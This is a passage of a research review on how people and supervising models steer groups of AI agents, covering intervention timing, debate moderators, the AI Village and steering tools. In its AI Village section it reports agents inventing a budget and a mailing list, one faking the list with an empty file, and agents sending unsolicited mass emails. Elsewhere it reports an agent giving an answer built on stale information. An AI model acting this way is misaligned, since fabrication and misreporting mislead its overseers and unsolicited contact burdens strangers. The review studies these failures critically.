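Better detection alone may not solve this. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) examined interventions made while agents were working on tasks. When a critic interrupted them, agents that usually succeeded got worse, in some cases drastically, while agents that usually failed gained only about 1 to 3 percentage points, even in favourable conditions. The paper recommends a small pilot to compare how often interventions rescue a failing run with how often they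 disrupt a successful one. If disruption is more common, it is better to let the runs finish and choose among the results. Ma and colleagues' midway corrections couldn't disrupt successful runs, because they applied only to runs that had already failed.

### Facilitators that rarely stay silent

The software could offer a model a turn after every message and let it decide whether to speak, instead of using a separate alarm. *Designing Synthetic Discussion Generation Systems* (Tsirmpas, Androutsopoulos and Pavlopoulos, 2025) tested this in simulated online arguments. The study used six open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, and in each discussion the same model played both the participants and the facilitator. Each discussion began with real comments from heated Reddit threads and ran for 15 participant turns. Each participant had a 30 percent chance of being a troll. After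 every comment, the facilitator could reply or stay silent by producing an empty message.

The facilitator was instructed to act only when necessary, but it intervened at nearly every opportunity. It did so throughout the discussions and with every set of instructions, including two based on guidelines for human facilitators. Only Qwen-32B intervened noticeably less. The researchers attribute this to its failure to produce toxic speech, which would have left less to correct.

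Another of their results suggests that the facilitators may instead have intervened because the software had called them, regardless of the state of the discussion. When the software gave ordinary participants the same choice, they spoke 97.3 percent of the time. Four of the models always spoke, and Qwen-32B again spoke least often, at 84.3 percent. Chat models learn to answer whatever they receive. If that is why the facilitators intervened, stricter instructions about when to intervene won't help much.

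The constant interventions did not make these discussions more hostile. On an automatic toxicity scale from 0 to 1, participants averaged 0.184 midway through discussions without a facilitator, and 0.03 to 0.04 less with one. Simulated participants may tolerate interruptions that would irritate people, though in one discussion they defended a troll against a facilitator they considered overbearing. The paper's conclusion that model facilitators "can not decide when to intervene" is too broad, because the study tested only compressed versions of six open models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, and gave them only the last three comments as context.

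### How people decide

A follow-up paper, *To Facilitate or Not to Facilitate* (Tsirmpas, Korre and Pavlopoulos, 2026), compared six open models with ten experts in computational social science. The models and experts read six-comment excerpts from human discussions, including Wikipedia disputes, public debates and radio programmes. They rated whether a facilitator should encourage good behaviour, discourage bad behaviour or do nothing.

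Most experts preferred to do nothing in a large majority of cases. The models chose to step in far more often, usually to offer encouragement. In 36 excerpts, no expert agreed with the majority of the models. The five most extreme cases all involved personal storytelling, such as a conversation about gender and changes in the job market. The models chose to offer praise in these cases, while the experts chose not to step in.

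This shows that the models differ from people, but not that the people were right, because nobody measured whether intervening would have improved the discussion. The experts also disagreed with each other. In one excerpt, some wanted to reward the politeness of the first comments, and others wanted to calm the argument that followed.

The models behaved differently when asked to predict whether the real facilitator would speak next. Some almost always predicted an intervention, and others hardly ever did. Most predicted too few interventions in the spoken discussions and too many in the Wikipedia disputes. How often a model favors intervention therefore depends on the question it is given as well as on the discussion.

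For this prediction task, the researchers also trained ModernBERT, a much smaller model that sorts text into categories, on records of past discussions. It was better than the language models at identifying when a facilitator spoke, but still not good. Depending on the dataset, only 32 to 42 percent of the interventions it predicted took place.

Software can also give the supervisor an explicit option not to intervene. The supervising agent in *Stop Wasting Your Tokens* (2025) reviews only interactions the system has flagged as risky. It can approve what the supervised agent is doing, add a short hint, correct the information that agent has received, or call in another agent to check the facts.

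Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, used a numerical threshold to decide when to intervene in groups of three people. After each message, GPT-5 scored three possible interventions from 0 to 100: summarising the discussion, prompting a quiet member and arguing against an emerging consensus. It sent the highest-scoring one only if the score was above 70, and dropped it if someone had written a new message in the meantime.

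Each group of three had to choose the best of three job candidates, and each member had some information that the others lacked. Without a facilitator, all three members chose the right candidate in 15 of 46 groups (32.6 percent). When GPT-5 facilitated without being told which candidate was best, the figure was 26 of 46 (56.5 percent), whether it wrote to the whole group or to each member privately.

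This is good evidence that a model can help people without knowing the answer, but weaker evidence for the threshold, because Córdova and colleagues didn't test the same messages on a fixed schedule. Success also required a unanimous vote, which facilitated groups were much more likely to reach, so some of the improvement may come from getting people to agree at all. A group of agents may benefit less if its members all have the same information, since a quiet member would have nothing to reveal.

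### Training a model to end the debate

After each round, the moderator in *Meta-Moderator* reads the question and the debaters' latest answers, then either continues the debate or stops it and gives a final answer. It can't advise the debaters or ask them anything.

To train it, the researchers ran full debates between two agents on 500 maths problems from GSM8K and 500 general-knowledge questions from MMLU, and saved every round as a separate example. Because they had the correct answers, they could mark whether either debater was right in that round. The model then earned a reward with three parts:

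$$R = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{control}} + R_{\text{answer}}$$

The first part of the reward is for output that the software can read. The second is for stopping the debate if a debater has the right answer and continuing if neither does. The third is for a correct final answer when the moderator stops. If each part is worth one point and a debater is right, stopping with the correct answer earns 3, stopping with a wrong one earns 2, and continuing earns 1. If neither debater is right, continuing earns 2 and stopping with a wrong answer earns 1. For each example, the model produces eight outputs, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

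This reward does not depend on later rounds, so the moderator learns to recognise whether a right answer is already present rather than predict whether more debate would produce one. It gets the same reward for continuing a debate that will never reach a right answer as for continuing one that is about to.

| Question set | One agent, step by step | Majority vote | Untrained judge | Untrained moderator | Trained moderator |
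|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 83.4 | 79.0 | 80.0 | 79.8 | 83.8 |
| AMC (competition maths) | 16.9 | 25.2 | 25.3 | 19.3 | 27.7 |
| MATH500 (harder maths) | 33.6 | 27.8 | 33.6 | 33.8 | 35.8 |
| StrategyQA | 67.4 | 66.4 | 63.0 | 68.8 | 72.0 |
| MMLU | 62.6 | 61.8 | 62.0 | 61.6 | 67.2 |

*Percentage of correct answers with Llama 3.1 8B in every role. The last four columns are debates between two agents.*

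The trained moderator scored highest on all five sets, including three it had not trained on. The untrained moderator had the same instructions and underlying model, so the training accounts for the difference in their scores. The gains were less consistent with Qwen 2.5 7B. Accuracy on MATH500 rose from 13.8 to 29.4 percent, but the untrained moderator scored slightly higher on MMLU.

On GSM8K, the moderated debate scored only 0.4 points higher than a single agent reasoning step by step, and it used about ten times as many tokens per question (3,522 against 336).

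Most of the improvement came from keeping right answers that the debaters had already found. On MMLU, a correct answer appeared in 385 debates under the untrained moderator, but it gave a wrong final answer in 77 of them. Under the trained moderator, a correct answer appeared in only 351 debates, perhaps because it stopped debates sooner, but it gave a wrong final answer in 15 of them. In one debate, both agents began with the correct option, "friendship". The untrained moderator let them continue until one agent argued that none of the options fitted and settled on "luxury", which the moderator then adopted. The trained moderator stopped the debate while both agents still agreed on "friendship".

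A supervisor needs a good way to choose among the answers as well as good timing. When the trained moderator decided only when to stop and a majority vote chose the answer, accuracy stayed within two points of an ordinary majority vote on every set. When the moderator only chose the answer, after a fixed three rounds, it also did worse than the full system.

### The reasons a model gives for stepping in

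Researchers can also ask a model to explain each decision to intervene. In *Understanding LLM Intervention Explanations in Multi-Party Human–Robot Interaction*, Spitale, Nigro and Cross (2026) had one language model direct two robots in conversations with 24 small groups of students. Each group had to agree on how to divide the rooms and costs of a shared flat. At every decision point, the model chose whether to intervene, which robot should speak and what it should say, and wrote a reason.

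The model intervened 467 times and held back 143 times, or 23 percent of the time. It was thus more restrained than most of the simulated facilitators, although the tasks and set-ups differ too much to show why. The researchers sorted its 610 reasons into five themes:

| Theme of the stated reason | Number |
|---|---|
| Moving the group towards agreement | 202 |
| Balancing participation, including letting people finish | 167 |
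| Raising the goals of the negotiation, such as fair prices | 152 |
| Keeping the conversation going | 59 |
| Assessing the state of the conversation | 30 |

These reasons may simply repeat the model's instructions, even though they sound like those of a considerate human chairperson. In half of the study's conditions, both robots had to move the group towards agreement. In the other half, one robot had to do that and the other had to challenge proposals. The model's reasons there followed the same division. When it chose the robot seeking agreement, it cited agreement 85 times and negotiation goals 29 times. When it chose the challenger, it cited agreement 9 times and negotiation goals 58 times.

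Spitale and colleagues avoid calling these texts "reasoning" because they do not claim to know how the model reached its decisions. A stated reason can be sensible without having influenced the decision. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, for example, agents often preferred their new answer before they had written any argument for it.

Here too, rerunning the decision is a better test of why a model stepped in than its explanation. If the model's explanation for interrupting the town's agents is that B hadn't mentioned cost, the supervisor can add a remark about cost to B's last message and run the decision again several times. If the model interrupts just as often, that omission probably wasn't the reason.

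## What happens when people steer groups of agents at work?

Agents at work edit files, fill in web forms and send emails, so a person who changes their instructions also has to deal with what the agents have already done. The organisation AI Digest has run the AI Village every weekday since 1 April 2025, and the Village's public records cover more than a year of people steering such a group.

### The AI Village

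Binksmith reported in *Introducing the AI Village* that the village launched with four agents, whose only goal was to raise as much money for charity as they could. By the time Binksmith wrote *How the AI Village works*, it had more than 15 agents, and they usually got a new goal every Monday.

Each agent has its own computer, an email account and access to a group chat. At every step, the software sends it a prompt with the organisers' description of its situation and tools, the agent's own memory, and recent events such as chat messages and its latest actions. The agent replies with an action, for example a click, a command or a chat message. The software carries out the action, takes a screenshot and prompts the agent again.

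The agents write their own memories. After every 40 actions, the software encourages an agent to note down whatever it wants to keep from its current context. The agent then starts a new context with its updated notes, which it has to shorten when they get too long.

The organisers set a goal by posting a message in the chat and putting a reminder in each agent's system prompt, where it stays all week. Binksmith mentions no such reminder for later steering messages, so an agent probably retains them only if it writes them down.

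Rewriting a note can also change what it means. In *More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026), the agent Gemini 3.1 had written a note to avoid some online threads because the agents there were only talking to themselves. When it shortened its memory, it kept the instruction but lost the reason, and the note became a warning about "context collapse within the simulation".

From April to August 2025, any viewer could write in the group chat, and some helped the agents. Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap* describes how Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried to thank donors at an email address it had made up, until a person pointed this out. Other viewers got agents to program a game, watch cat videos or teach maths in Spanish, and the organisers had to moderate the chat earlier than they had planned.

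The organisers closed the chat to viewers once newer models could work without such help, because they wanted to see what the agents would do on their own. They now send a message to start each goal and perhaps one to four steering messages a week. The agents run for 20 hours a week, so that is one steering message for every 5 to 20 hours of work. They send these when the software fails or has confused the agents, and sometimes when the agents have strayed far from the goal. But they often let agents stray to see what happens, so the small number of messages doesn't show that the agents rarely needed correction.

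### Two corrections that worked and one that didn't

In May 2025, the agents set out to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. According to AI Village's *The Story of the World's First AI-Organized Event*, they spent weeks looking for a venue, using a budget that OpenAI's o3 had made up. By day 20, the organisers had asked them to drop the search and pick a park. o3 immediately chose Dolores Park in San Francisco, where 23 people came to the event on 18 June.

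Viewers had less success correcting another of o3's inventions, a mailing list of 93 people. When o3 told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name. All four agents then spent four days trying to recover the list, although several people told them repeatedly that it had never existed. Claude Opus 4 tried to rebuild it from its own mailbox and ended up with a list of the agents and the help desk.

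The organisers' messages may have worked better than the viewers' because of what they said, rather than who sent them. The organisers gave the agents something else to do, and choosing a park meant the agents no longer needed to search for a venue. The viewers only denied that the list existed, while Sonnet's empty file seemed to confirm that it did. The agents also tended to accept things o3 made up and write them into their memories. The viewers might have had more success with "Invite the people who have already signed up" than with "there is no list".

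Telling agents to stop doing something can also leave them with nothing to do. During the first fundraiser, the organisers urged the agents to spend less time writing documents and progress trackers. Afterwards, the agents were still easily distracted by viewers or didn't know what to do next.

Outsiders could still influence the agents after the chat closed. In AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), the agents pursued that goal by sending hundreds of unsolicited emails thanking developers and teachers. After two well-known programmers, Dan Abramov and Guido van Rossum, complained, the agents switched to writing internal guidance about consent and building a prototype of an opt-in service. Agents now need the organisers' approval before they contact people who haven't written to them first. The organisers review each request, so this control doesn't depend on the agents remembering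 an instruction.

### Why the Village is not a controlled test

The Village's agents raised about $2,000 in a 2025 fundraiser with an open chat and $510 in a 2026 fundraiser with a closed chat, although the later models were more capable. Tekofsky's main explanation is that viewers were also the main donors and fewer people followed the second fundraiser, so the drop doesn't necessarily show that viewers' advice was worth a lot of money. The novelty of a fundraiser run by AI had also worn off, and the 2026 agents mostly promoted theirs to other AI agents.

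Tekofsky therefore compares the project to anthropology in a real village. Nobody ran the same week both with and without a steering message. The organisers also tend to write when something has gone wrong, so weeks with many messages could look worse than weeks with few, even if every message helped.

A proper control run would need a copy of every agent's memory, computer and inbox, and it still couldn't reproduce the people who answer the agents' emails. Researchers could attempt a smaller test using the Village's records, which AI Digest has released to them. They could try to reconstruct an agent's prompt from just after a steering message, then run the agent's next few steps with and without that message.

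### Changing a request in the middle of a task

With a single agent and a copy of a website, researchers can repeat the task. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, created InterruptBench from 165 web tasks, such as finding a route on a map or managing an online shop. A language model rewrote the request for each task in three ways:

- *Addition*: the user leaves out a detail and supplies it later.
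- *Revision*: the user gives a wrong detail and then corrects it.
- *Retraction*: the user includes an unnecessary condition and then withdraws it.

The researchers first ran each agent without the update and counted its actions. They then replayed the run and inserted the update 60 percent of the way through. In both cases, they judged success by the final request.

| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
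|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13 → 55 | 2 → 54 | 30 → 52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13 → 44 | 4 → 41 | 26 → 39 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8 → 38 | 5 → 37 | 18 → 38 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12 → 30 | 2 → 26 | 16 → 30 |
| Qwen3-235B | 8 → 27 | 1 → 26 | 20 → 28 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 8 → 22 | 2 → 18 | 13 → 19 |

*Percentage of tasks completed without the update → with it, calculated from the paper's counts. The paper's appendix reverses the labels for revision and retraction, but its success curves show which way round they belong.*

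Every model used the updates to some extent. Retractions made the least difference, because an agent may still reach the right result without being told that a condition no longer applies. Most successful runs finished within about ten actions of the update.

Zou and colleagues' comparison doesn't establish their conclusion that interruptions remain difficult for strong models, because the agents in the uninterrupted runs never received the missing information. Opus failed 45 percent of the tasks with additions, but it might have failed many of them even with the complete request from the start. A third set of runs with the complete request would have separated the difficulty of the interruption from that of the task. The models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

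An agent was comparing walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh when the user added that the trip should start at Randyland, elsewhere in the city. In the failed run, the agent left the old starting point in the map's "From" field and reported times for the wrong route. In the successful run, it changed the field and recalculated the route before answering. An agent that says it has understood a new instruction may therefore still be using the old information.

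Changing an instruction is harder with a group of agents because the old information can be in several places. One agent may have the old starting point in its browser, another may have the old travel time in its notes, and a third may already have put that time in a report. The person has to get the change to all of them, and each has to correct its own work. If each of four agents independently made the correction 90 percent of the time, all four would make it about 66 percent of the time.

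An agent that misses the change can also bring the old information back. Suppose the town's supervisor corrects the price of the ferry, but agent C still has the old price in a spreadsheet. When C later sends its figures to A, they look like new information from a colleague. Referring everyone to a shared file may not help either. In AI Digest's *Start a Substack and join the blogosphere* (2025), the Village's agents spent nine days trying to fix an automated process on the programming site GitHub before discovering that the same files and web pages looked different to different agents.

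### Going back instead of adding a correction

A supervisor can avoid some of this by returning the whole group to a point before the mistake. Epperson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, built AGDebugger to do this. They first interviewed five Microsoft developers who had built groups of agents. The developers had trouble finding errors in conversations that often ran to 50 or 100 messages. They also had no good way to pause a run, return to an earlier point and try something else. To test a change to an agent's settings, they had to restart from the beginning, and the same error might not occur again.

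AGDebugger saves every agent's state before the software processes each message. For an agent that browses the web, that state includes the page it has open and how far it has scrolled. When a person edits an old message, the tool restores all the agents to that point and continues from the edited message. It keeps the original run for comparison.

Suppose an orchestrator asks a browsing agent which New York Yankees player had the most walks in 1977. The browsing agent misreads the table, and the group writes another 40 messages about the wrong player. If the supervisor then adds "that is the wrong player", all 40 messages stay in the transcript, and the agents have to work out which of their conclusions depended on the mistake. If the supervisor instead changes the original request to "sort the table by walks and report the first row", the new run doesn't contain those messages, and the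 browsing agent receives the edited request as though the orchestrator had written it.

Going back to edit an earlier message has drawbacks too. The group loses any good work it did after that message, and it may repeat its mistake because it has no record of it. The software also can't take back an email. If the agents had already emailed a customer, they might do so again in the new run because their contexts wouldn't include the first email.

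The user study had two parts, with 14 participants in all. In the first, six people looked for the errors in two failed runs of Magentic-One, the team Ma and colleagues studied. They used AGDebugger for one run and a version without the reset feature for the other. Participants read for about 10 of their 15 minutes before trying an edit. They described the errors equally well with both versions, though five of the six preferred the full one.

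In the second part, eight people got a list of known errors and had 30 minutes to steer one failed run to the right answer. They made 24 edits, of which 14 made an instruction more specific, five simplified an instruction and five changed the plan. Two people succeeded. One suggested writing code instead of searching the web, and the other told the agents to sort a table first.

Both had edited messages near the start of the run. This fits the finding by Ma and colleagues that corrections in the middle of a run fixed some failures, while criticism at the end fixed none. But two successes are very little evidence, and a rerun can succeed by chance. Chance is less likely here because the team had consistently failed these tasks before, but the participants could have checked by running each successful edit several times. The study also didn't compare edits with corrections added at the end.

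Some sensible edits failed because the participants didn't know how the agents worked. The browsing agent could do only one thing per instruction, so it failed when someone asked it to visit three websites. Nobody changed an agent's system prompt or model, apparently for fear of breaking something.

### Changing the plan instead of the messages

In some groups, a planner first divides the work into steps and assigns each to an agent. A person can then steer the group by editing the plan. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces AMBIPOM, which displays each step of the plan as a box, with an arrow between two boxes when one step needs the other's result.

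He and colleagues describe an intervention along three dimensions. Its *mode* is either semantic, when the person writes a comment for the planner, or structural, when the person edits the diagram. Its *scope* is the whole plan or only selected steps. Its *level* is low for single changes, such as deleting an arrow, and high for compound ones, such as merging several steps.

| Intervention | What happens | How it worked for participants |
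|---|---|---|
| Manual edit | The person changes individual steps or arrows | Most control, most effort |
| Assisted edit | The person selects steps, and the planner merges or splits them | A compromise between effort and control |
| Comment on the whole plan | The planner rewrites everything | Little effort, but a risk of damaging good parts |
| Comment on selected steps | The planner rewrites only those steps | The rest is safe, but choosing the right steps is difficult |

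Thirteen people from one research lab repaired faulty plans for eight questions. They used the full system for four questions and a simpler version, with only manual edits and comments on the whole plan, for the other four. The extra options did not improve the results. Participants got the right final answer on 33 of 52 tasks (63.5 percent) with the full system and 37 of 52 (71.2 percent) with the simpler one, a difference that could easily be chance. Editing the diagram took less mental effort with the full system (3.9 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.4), but participants performed more operations (45 on average, compared with 30).

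Most people combined methods. They made large changes to the plan by commenting on it, fixed the details by hand and then ran it. Nobody named manual editing as their favourite method, but participants used it when they wanted precise control. Of their 178 comments, 169 told the planner what to do, and the other nine described a problem for it to solve.

Participants also checked less as they got tired. Early in a session they inspected intermediate results, but later they accepted answers that looked plausible, and their trust in the assisted edits grew. If a supervisor has to approve every change, they may therefore decide carefully only at first.

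In a separate test without people, the researchers damaged correct plans in known ways and gave the planner a comment describing the repair. On maths problems, plans repaired through comments on the whole plan produced the right answer 84.0 percent of the time. Plans repaired through comments on selected steps did so 54.5 percent of the time when the planner could read only those steps and 65.7 percent when it could read the rest as well. Comments on selected steps did worst when the repair was to merge parallel steps (2.0 percent, compared with 76.0 for comments on the whole plan) or to add a new step (12.8 compared with 86.0). They did slightly better than comments on the whole plan when the repair was to reword an existing step (90.0 compared with 86.0).

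A planner that can read only part of the plan may not account for what the other parts require. But the wording of the comments may also explain some of the gap, because comments on the whole plan named the exact steps to change, while comments on selected steps deliberately didn't name them.

The test also suggests that participants overestimated the risk that the planner would rewrite the whole plan. For every kind of repair, the planner left at least 97 percent of the other steps unchanged. But participants' comments were probably less precise than the ones in the test, and vague comments may cause more unwanted changes.

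### Tracing what a change affects

AGDebugger and AMBIPOM both require the person to know which messages or steps need to change. In *BoardroomAI*, Manivannan (2026) proposes calculating this from a record of what each conclusion depends on. In the paper's example, specialist agents for finance, marketing, law and operations have recommended a staged product launch on a budget of 100 million. The person in charge then cuts the budget to 40 million. This rules out a launch that relies on paid advertising, but the case for working with regional partners still holds, as do the legal conclusions unrelated to the budget.

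BoardroomAI stores the discussion as a *decision graph*. Its items are facts, assumptions, constraints, claims, objections, options, risks and decisions, and its links show which items support or contradict others. A claim can have several independent justifications, each of which is a set of premises. The claim stands as long as at least one set is intact:

$$\text{supportable}(v) = \bigvee_{J \in L(v)} \text{ok}(J)$$

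Here $v$ is the claim, $L(v)$ is its list of justifications, and $\text{ok}(J)$ is true if every premise in $J$ still holds and no objection defeats the inference. The symbol $\bigvee$ means "or". Suppose the claim is "we can launch this year", and either advertising or regional partners would be enough to justify it. If the budget cut rules out advertising, the claim has less support but still holds. If the partners withdraw too, it has no support left, and the software marks it as out of date.

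When a person makes a change, the software works through the graph:

1. It records the change as an edit, for example by replacing the old budget with the new one.
2. It rechecks every item that depends directly on the edited one.
3. If an item's status or remaining support has changed, it rechecks whatever depends on that item. Otherwise it goes no further along that path.
4. It calls on the specialists needed to repair the affected items, and then puts together a new decision.

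If the overall goal changes or the links seem unreliable, the group starts the whole discussion again.

Manivannan first tested the tracing on 600 computer-generated graphs, without any language models. In all 600, the tracing found the same affected items as a full recalculation, which confirms that the program works as designed when the graph contains every link. It inspected 14.6 percent of the items on average, compared with 59.8 percent for a simpler method that follows every link from the changed item.

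Real graphs will probably have gaps, because language models or people have to notice what depends on what. When Manivannan deleted 10 percent of the links at random, the software still found 90.6 percent of the affected items on average, but it found all of them in only 60.4 percent of cases. With 30 percent of the links missing, that fell to 23.8 percent. An item that the software misses keeps its old conclusion and isn't marked as out of date. The test didn't include wrong links, and Manivannan had switched off the option of starting again.

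A pilot with GPT-5.6 Terra tested the whole procedure on 12 invented business decisions. Each had four options and a hidden change that altered which option was best. A program introduced the changes, so no person steered the agents. The graphs were complete.

| Set-up | Runs | Valid new decisions | Unaffected items left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent revising its answer | 36 | 100% | 45% |
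| Group that discusses everything again | 36 | 100% | 0% |
| Group with the graph, redoing everything | 12 | 100% | 0% |
| Group with the graph, redoing only affected items | 12 | 50% | 100% |

The selective method identified every affected item and left all the others alone, but it produced a valid decision in only six of the 12 cases and declined to decide in the other six. The agent that made the final decision received the affected items and a few hand-picked premises, but not always the unchanged constraints and criteria it needed. In the town's case, the agent might be told that the budget had fallen to two million but not that ambulances must still be able to cross the river. It then couldn't confirm that the ferry was acceptable.

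Declining to decide is better than making a wrong decision, but a single agent without a graph made a valid decision in all 36 of its runs, so the cases were too easy to show that a group needs this method. The selective method called on only 11 percent fewer specialists, because the changes affected 62 percent of the items on average. The reduction might be larger in a long discussion where a change affects only a few conclusions.

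Manivannan proposes sending the final agent all the relevant constraints, criteria, surviving options, open objections and evidence along with the affected items. The pilot did not test this. The extra material should leave fewer cases that the agent can't decide, but it would also reduce the savings from not repeating the whole discussion.
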